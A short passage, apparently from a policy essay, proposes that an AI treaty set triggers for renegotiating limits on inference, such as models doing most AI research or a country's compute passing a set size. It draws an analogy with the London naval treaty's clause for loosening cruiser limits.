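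Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance when to reconsider inference. The London treaty had a similar clause for loosening its limits. If a country outside the cruiser limits built enough ships to threaten a member, that member could notify the others and exceed its own limit, and the others could then build more in proportion. An AI treaty could instead require talks on inference once models could carry out most AI research, or once either country's computing fleet passed a certain size. MIRI's condition for leaving inference unrestricted already depends on the first trigger, but the second would be easier to measure.
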